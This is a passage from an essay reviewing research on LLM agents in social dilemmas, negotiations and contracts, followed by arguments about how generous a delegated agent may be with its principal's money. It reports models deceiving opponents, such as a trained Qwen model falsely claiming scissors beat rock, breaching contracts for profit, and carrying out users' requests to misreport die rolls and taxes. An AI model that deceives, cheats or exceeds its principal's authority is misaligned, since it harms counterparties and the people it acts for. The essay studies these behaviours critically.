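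A model can still lose heavily when its partners are other models. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five play six games for ten rounds each. Before each choice, players made a private plan and then a non-binding public announcement of what they would do. The largest losses came in the diner's dilemma, where players order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each player earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one.

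When one copy of Llama 4 Maverick played with four copies of GPT-5.2, it earned an average of 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37 each. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Maverick could have guaranteed itself at least 2 a round by always ordering the expensive meal.

In an example round in the prompts, one player orders the expensive meal and earns 6.8, while the other four earn 1.8. Ordering the expensive meal therefore raises a player's own earnings by 3.8 and lowers each of the others' by 1.2. If the GPT and Claude players always ordered it, Llama's earnings imply that it chose the cheap meal in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT and 52 percent with Claude. The majority's earnings fit those rates almost exactly.

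In groups made up only of its own copies, Llama chose the cheap meal nearly every time. It therefore responded to defection, but not enough to avoid being exploited.

Shi and colleagues think Llama trusted the others' announcements, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. That may be right for the mixed groups, but it doesn't fit the all-Llama groups well, because players there usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they can't have taken announcements literally. Altruism is not a very good explanation either, since choosing the cheap meal is worthwhile only for a player who weights the others' payoffs at about 0.79 of its own, and the prompt told every player to maximise its own outcome.

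The gaps were much smaller in the other games, reaching 0.45 in the public goods game. When GPT and Claude shared a table, neither exploited the other, because both always ordered the expensive meal.

### Opponents that learn

A fixed opponent can exploit only the habits an agent already has, but one that uses *opponent shaping* influences how the agent learns and may be able to create new ones. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model.

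Both copies learned by *reinforcement learning*, which makes choices more likely if they led to high rewards. The ordinary learner received only the last round as input and updated after every 20-round episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper received a running count of all earlier outcomes and updated only after five episodes. Its training therefore reinforced moves that raised its later rewards by changing what the learner did.

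Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1.00 a round each. A shaper earned 3.96, while its opponent earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

The victim's training rewarded only its own payoff, so it was not generous in any useful sense. How often it cooperated at the start also made little difference. Victims that began by cooperating about 75 percent of the time ended with a payoff of 0.01 a round, and those that began at 25 percent ended with 0.07.

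Shaping can also help the other player. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper most for mutual cooperation, its opponent earned 2.86 a round. Most deployed models don't retrain after every few games, so exploitation through shaping is unlikely unless developers train models on records of their interactions with other agents.

A model can also learn to exploit another model that stays fixed. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. In their game, two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best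 if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

The small model gradually learned to take more than its share. In some conversations it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B gullibly accepted this false account of who valued the coins and gave them up. A player who cared only about the total payoff would have made the same mistake. GPT-5 nano was exploited in a similar way, though only in a single training run.

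### Training models to cooperate safely

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem of exploitation, because it tends to remove cooperation too. When Piche and colleagues rewarded models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for their own payoffs, all became greedy. Rewarding each model for both players' payoffs produced cooperators that greedy models could easily exploit.

Their alternative, *Advantage Alignment*, builds a form of reciprocity into the training. Let Aₜ be the agent's *advantage* in round t, meaning how much better its action turned out for it than expected, and let Bₜ be the same quantity for the opponent. Ordinary training makes the action more likely if Aₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

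Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose an action doesn't affect the agent but helps the opponent by 1, and βγ is 1. If the agent has recently done well and the sum is 2, the total is 2, so training makes the helpful action more likely. If the agent has recently done badly and the sum is −2, training makes the same action less likely. The model therefore learns to help opponents when it has done well and to stop when it has done badly.

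These are the average payoffs per round in the coin game:

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

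Models trained this way lost little to greedy opponents and kept much of the gain from cooperation. They also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent, so training a model to resist exploitation did not stop it from exploiting others. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model against a fixed Advantage Alignment player, the new model learned to cooperate because that earned the highest reward.

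The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts with Olmo 3, another small model, broke down into malformed text. All the experiments used two-player games.

### Breaking contracts and being cheated

Business contracts offer a more realistic test, because one side often has to perform before the other. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) simulated a caterer and a customer over eleven weeks. Payments and deliveries alternated, beginning and ending with a payment. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles under 180 ready-made contracts, with instructions to maximise their own utility.

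The first set of partners were programs that kept the contract as long as the model did. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first:

| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had all the food. This is the last-round defection from the earlier example, and it is profitable because the supplier has nothing left to withhold. The model ended with $366 in value on average, compared with $344 for a program that honoured the contract unless the supplier broke it.

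Some breaches were mistakes. Based on the models' written reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 classified 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of suppliers'. Gemini's breaches as a supplier were mostly planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. However, easier contracts didn't reduce the breach rate, so difficulty can't be the main cause. Forbidding unprovoked breaches in the prompt, or describing the dealings as repeated, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. The models were apparently following the instruction to maximise utility, so we can infer little about how they would treat a partner without that instruction.

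Other partners never performed at all. Comparing the models with a program that keeps its side whatever happens gives a direct measure of exploitability. The figures below are average losses, in dollars, relative to a player that stops as soon as the partner breaks the contract:

| Player | Loss as customer | Loss as supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always complies | 89.1 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.8 | 19.6 |
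| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −2.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost impossible to exploit in this way. Claude Opus 5 also protected itself fairly well as a customer, but as a supplier it lost about 70 percent as much as the program that always complied. It started with only $20 or $40, and it should have been wary because the customer missed a payment in the first week, before Opus 5 had bought any ingredients. All three models eventually stopped supplying.

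Kindness is an unlikely explanation for that loss, because the same model, in the same role, broke 42 percent of its contracts with customers who had paid on time. A model that cared about its customers' payoffs would not favour the ones who cheated. Sajja and colleagues describe Opus 5 as slow to react, and that kind of explanation fits both results better.

### Bad bargains

An agent can also lose money by agreeing to a poor deal, even if no one breaks a promise. Sajja and colleagues had the three models negotiate catering contracts with one another, and about 15 percent of the accepted deals left a party worse off, on average, than walking away would have.

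These deals came mainly from the environments in which prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied most. In one of them, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average, whereas all nine did in four of the six environments. A generous negotiator would give too much away even when prices were predictable, so the pattern suggests that the models misjudged what uncertain contracts were worth. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better.

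Small models can be very passive negotiators. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, studied Qwen3 4B as a *delegate*, an agent that negotiates for someone else. In one task, a buyer's agent haggles with a seller, and each side has a private limit. The agent's score is the share of the gap between the two limits that it wins for the buyer:

score = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

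Before training that rewarded good outcomes, the model scored 0.174, equivalent to a price of about $93 if the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60. Some of the low average may come from negotiations that ended without a deal, which count as zero. After the training, the model scored 0.838, equivalent to a price of about $66.

The trained model also opened below the buyer's target price 78 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the untrained model. A buyer who opens at her target can't raise her offer without exceeding it. Training in the price games began with examples of bargaining, so the model may have learned a skill it lacked rather than lost concern for the seller.

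Hua and colleagues argue that agreeable assistants make poor delegates because they reveal private information and give way at the first resistance. They extend this claim to frontier models, but the models' scores only partly support it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.727 in the same task, below the trained small model, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.985, which means the seller was accepting almost the lowest price it could.

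Trials with real customers are rarer. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, run a small shop in its office. Customers talked the model into handing out discount codes, it gave some goods away, and the shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too quick to grant requests. But the model also passed up $100 for drinks that cost about $15, a mistake that didn't help the customer. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) used simulated customers and businesses, and found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. This also costs the buyer money, but it benefits the fastest seller, whether or not that seller is the neediest.

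### Which losses come from kindness

An agent that hands over $20 too much may want the other side to have it, may have believed a false claim, or may not have realised that it could keep the money. Researchers could tell these apart by changing what the agent knows. If the agent stops giving once it can verify the claims, it was gullible. If it stops when the prompt sets out how much each option would earn, it was bargaining badly. Only giving that continues after both changes is good evidence of generosity. The large ultimatum offers described earlier, in which proposers gave up much of what they could have earned, would need the same checks.

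None of the experiments above applied both tests, but some explanations are more plausible than others. GPT-OSS-120B was deceived, and Qwen3 4B probably could not bargain. Llama 4 Maverick comes closest to exploitable kindness because it kept ordering the cheap meal for ten rounds while the others ran up the bill, but misplaced trust could also explain this. Qwen3-235B, which paid more into Huynh and colleagues' disaster fund when its partners paid nothing, might also qualify, unless it lost count.

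For the strongest current models, the remaining risk is mostly in settings where retaliation comes late or not at all. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round. A partner who had cooperated until then could have defected without retaliation, but the model would have lost only 3 of the 100 points that steady cooperation earns. A supplier that delivers everything before it is paid has no such limit on its losses. Whether an agent may take that risk with someone else's money depends on what it owes that person, which the next section discusses.

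## Whether an agent should be more generous than the person it acts for

Suppose a woman has an AI agent sell her old piano. A buyer has offered $500 and let slip that he could pay $600, but he is a student with little money, so the agent accepts the $500. If she had made that choice herself, it would have been altruistic, because she would have given up $100 to help him. When the agent makes the choice, she still loses the $100, and the agent gives up nothing of its own. She is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for.

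An agent spending one person's money should be judged against what that person would give, not against the human average. An agent that always gave 28 percent, the average in Engel's dictator games, would give too much for the roughly one third of principals who would give nothing and too little for those who would give half.

### Advice that the principal can refuse

An agent that only recommends the $500 deal leaves the decision to her. She can say no if she has the facts, but the agent's advice can still mislead her, for example by leaving out that the buyer could pay more. An agent that accepts the offer without asking her has given up her $100 by the time she hears about it.

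In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in practice. They had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an adviser in one game, suggesting each move but letting the player change it; a coach in another, commenting on the player's own plan; and a delegate in the third, making moves the player couldn't veto. Players could always move by hand instead of using it.

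The table shows which kind of help players would choose again and how much access to it changed the group's gains. A gain of 1 is the most a group could earn, and groups without AI averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment.

| Help available | Would choose it again | Change in group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| None | 21% | |

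Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and it was no longer significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. Each trade also needed the other side's agreement, so these gains were not gifts. But the experiment shows how people use the power to refuse. Players who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged 71 percent of the time. With the coach, they kept their first decision to accept or reject a trade 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

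People therefore seem much more likely to accept a generous suggestion if they see it before deciding for themselves. Time pressure may have strengthened this effect, since each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. Some models also offer less when advising a person than when playing for themselves, which makes their advice less worrying than their own play.

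### The argument from loyalty

The simplest case against the discount has three premises:

1. The piano, and whatever it sells for, belongs to the principal.
2. Giving away someone's property without her consent wrongs her, even if the cause is good.
3. She asked the agent to sell a piano and did not ask it to help students.

It follows that the agent should hold out for $600.

American law on human agents supports the same conclusion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard definition of agency as a "fiduciary relationship" in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent owes her a *duty of loyalty*, and *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that everything the agent does as part of the relationship must therefore be for her benefit. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them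 for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference.

The principal loses money in both cases, though the widget agent enriches itself and the piano agent gains nothing from its kindness. That difference could matter under the duty of loyalty, which exists mainly to control conflicts of interest, because the piano agent has no such conflict. But the rules on authority apply even when the agent keeps nothing. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra $50 was beyond its authority, the agent has to pay it.

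A human agent who feels sorry for the student can therefore make up the $100 herself. An AI agent has no money of its own, and Riedl and Desai point out that the penalties that discipline human agents don't apply to software. Unless the developer pays, the principal bears the whole cost, so the case for restraint is stronger for an AI agent than for a human.

The third premise is easier to dispute, because nobody tells an agent everything she wants. The law allows for this with *implied authority*, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require, such as choosing a courier. A seller probably wants her agent to be polite and might accept $20 less for a quick sale. But an instruction to sell a piano is much weaker evidence that she wants to subsidise the buyer. If she does want that, an agent that acts on her wish is no more generous than she is, and the loyalty argument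 is no objection to it.

Requiring an agent to be loyal also protects the user from favouritism that looks like generosity. Riedl and Desai worry about an agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because its developer has a deal with the seller. A user who sees only the final price can't tell whether the agent was favouring the seller, being kind or bargaining badly. A rule that agents never give away the user's money without permission would forbid all three.

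### Limits set by other people's rights

Suppose the student asks whether the piano has a cracked soundboard, and it does. The seller has no right to lie about it, so she can't give her agent that right. She does have the right to refuse him a discount, so her agent may refuse it too. On this view, an agent should serve its principal fully while respecting other people's rights, and has no duty to be generous beyond that. Riedl and Desai make the legal version of this point, writing that the principal's authority "never supersedes the law".

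These limits matter because people ask agents to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, with a six earning the most. About 95 percent were honest when they reported ten rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules for a program to follow, 50 percent when they chose the examples it learned from, and 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The last two methods let people get a dishonest report without asking for one.

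The 15 percent is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and someone who set it at random would have picked that one 14 percent of the time. However, Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the size of the reported rolls as a continuous measure.

They then had people write instructions in ordinary language and gave those instructions to four language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. In a second task, people declared earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of such requests across the two tasks, although they had a financial incentive to obey.

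These models are several generations old, so the rates may be out of date. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were also among the models that almost always chose the altruistic option in Cheung and colleagues' vignettes when that option required only inaction. A model can give more altruistic answers than people do to moral questions and still be more willing than people to take money from a charity when its principal asks. An agent that is generous by default therefore still needs firm limits. The most effective limit that Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions.

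A view based only on rights permits too much. In Dawes's example of the pollution alert, a resident who drives to work violates nobody's rights in any obvious way, and neither would an agent that sent her car out. If every agent reasoned like this, everyone would breathe worse air. A defender of the view can reply that the authorities should ban driving for the day, which would bind all residents at once. An agent that left one car at home would place the whole burden on its own principal and hardly improve the air.

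### The common-good argument and the choice of agent

The argument for more generous agents starts from the same example. As people hand more decisions in social dilemmas to agents, cooperation will depend on how the agents tend to act. If every agent cooperated more than the person it acts for would, all of those people could end up better off. On this argument, each agent should do so.

The last step doesn't follow. What a user gains from cooperation depends on other people's agents, and she chooses only her own. Suppose two users each pick an agent that always cooperates or one that always defects, and the agents then play a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier:

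| First user's agent | Second user's agent | First user earns | Second user earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 3 | 3 |
| Selfish | Cooperative | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperative | Selfish | 0 | 5 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 1 | 1 |

The first user earns more with a selfish agent whatever the second user picks (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the second user. Their choice of agents is itself a prisoner's dilemma, so they still face the problem after handing the decision to software.

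A developer may not solve this by making all its agents cooperative, because each customer could still earn more by switching to a competitor. Suppose the developer supplies 60 percent of users, everyone else has a selfish agent, and agents meet at random. The developer's customers earn 1.8 on average, which is better than the 1 they would earn if all agents were selfish, but the other users earn 3.4.

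In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about regulation. They write that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, "their exploitation may become the rule". They also describe a simulation in which individuals became less cooperative when the artificial agents around them seemed cooperative enough.

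Conditional agents change the choice. Suppose a share p of other users have tit-for-tat agents and the rest have agents that always defect. With the ten-round scores given earlier for these two habits, a user expects

30p + 9(1 − p)

with a tit-for-tat agent and 14p + 10(1 − p) with a selfish one. The first is larger when p is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. A user who expects to meet nobody else with such an agent would still pick the selfish one, but a small group of early adopters would be enough to make cooperation pay.

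Agents that meet only once can't retaliate, so they need some way to recognise each other. Suppose a conditional agent cooperates only with agents it identifies as its own kind, and it identifies each agent it meets correctly with probability q. When two conditional agents meet, each earns 1 + 3q − q² on average. A selfish agent that meets one earns 5 − 4q, because the conditional agent sometimes mistakes it for a cooperator. The first figure is larger only when q is above about 0.63. Below that, the selfish agent is the better choice however many other users have a conditional one. When q is 0.9, the conditional agent is the better choice once about 6 percent of other users have one.

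Today's agents don't reliably reveal whether they will cooperate. Riedl and Desai want agents to disclose whom they act for, but others can infer little from a principal's name about whether her agent will cooperate. People may not even reveal that they are using an agent. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people let a language model make 41 percent of their decisions when their partners couldn't see that they had done so.

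When agents cooperate only if others do, the common-good argument works, but it no longer conflicts with loyalty. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates because doing so benefits its principal. The argument gives the piano seller's agent no reason to offer the discount, since the student will never be able to return the favour.

### What people choose when they delegate

In one experiment, people did choose cooperative agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the six-player disaster game described earlier, with a 90 percent risk of losing everything if a group missed its target. Some participants played for themselves. Others picked one of five simple programs to play for them, or set a program's rules. The programs were named only with letters, so nobody chose one because its name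 sounded generous.

| Who played | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Programs that people picked | 13 of 15 |
| Programs that people configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Delegation may have helped because it committed people to a plan before anyone could disappoint them. Among those who configured their own program, 31 percent had it contribute its equal share of 2 units every round, and only 8 percent had it contribute nothing. Groups made up entirely of programs succeeded in 20 of 23 cases, but with so few groups, a gap at least this large between them and the all-human groups would arise about one time in five even if delegation made no difference.

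Cooperating is also much more rewarding in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other five players pay 20 units each, the sixth decides whether the group meets the target. By paying her share, she keeps 20 units for certain instead of 4 on average. A purely selfish principal would therefore want a cooperative agent if she expected the others to pay.

People seem to delegate differently when giving brings no return. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a modified dictator game run by Hamman and colleagues, in which principals tended to choose the human agents who would donate least. Donations were lower than when people decided for themselves. These results are consistent with each other if people want an agent that cooperates when cooperation protects their own money, but are glad to have someone else be stingy for them when it doesn't.

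People also underestimated how cooperative the programs were. In the mixed groups that missed the target, 80 percent of the human players thought that people had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed slightly more. If people underestimate other people's agents in the same way, they may choose a selfish agent to protect themselves, even where a cooperative one would serve them better.

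### Asking first

If the piano seller would be happy to help a student, an agent that insists on $600 serves her badly too. According to the argument from consent, what counts as serving her depends on her own values, which the agent often doesn't know. The agent should therefore ask her or, if it can't, do what she would approve of after thinking it over.

Asking has a drawback, since people delegate in order to be left alone. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and asks whether, when and how often the agent must come back for consent. A rough answer is to compare the expected loss from not asking with the burden of the interruption. If there is a 30 percent chance that the seller would object to a $100 discount, granting it without asking costs her $30 in expectation, which is enough to justify a short message, though a $2 discount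 would not be.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the agent announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the user stops it. This makes the action closer to advice. They warn that the benefit shrinks if the user feels obliged to check everything, and that a user who never looks hasn't meaningfully consented.

Relying on a person's considered values is riskier, because the agent could substitute its own. People may give less than they think they should, so an agent could treat an even split as the person's considered view and give away money she would have kept. GPT-4's overestimates of human giving, described earlier, suggest that a model might make this mistake by accident. Her past choices in similar cases are better evidence of her values than what most people would approve of.

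When the agent doesn't know how generous the person wants to be and can't ask, it should usually make the smaller gift. The seller can still send the student $100 tomorrow, but she can't decently ask for it back once the agent has given it. This reasoning fails when the chance to cooperate will pass or a partner will retaliate if the agent holds back, because keeping the money can then cost her more than giving it away.

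### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidelines combine several of these positions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says the model should be "genuinely helpful to the people it works with or on behalf of", and also to society. It describes helpfulness as reflecting care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which is close to considered values. When priorities conflict, being ethical generally comes before being helpful, so Claude should not cheat the student even if the seller asks it to. The document also distinguishes principals from third parties, but Claude should still give third parties' interests some weight. The model must judge how much weight a stranger's $100 deserves against the user's.

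OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the risk that the assistant "might pursue the wrong objective" because it misunderstands the task or a third party misleads it. To guard against this, the assistant should follow the "chain of command", which ranks the instructions it receives. An unrequested discount for the student could naturally be read as a wrong objective, especially if he had talked the agent into it. The document's own example of a misleading third party is a website with hidden malicious instructions, which is more hostile than the student.

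OpenAI also distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override, which matters for the choice-of-agent dilemma. If cooperation is only a default, users keep control of their own money, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma each user gains by switching it off. A fixed rule would stop OpenAI's users from defecting against each other, but it would also leave them cooperating with the selfish agents of other companies' customers.
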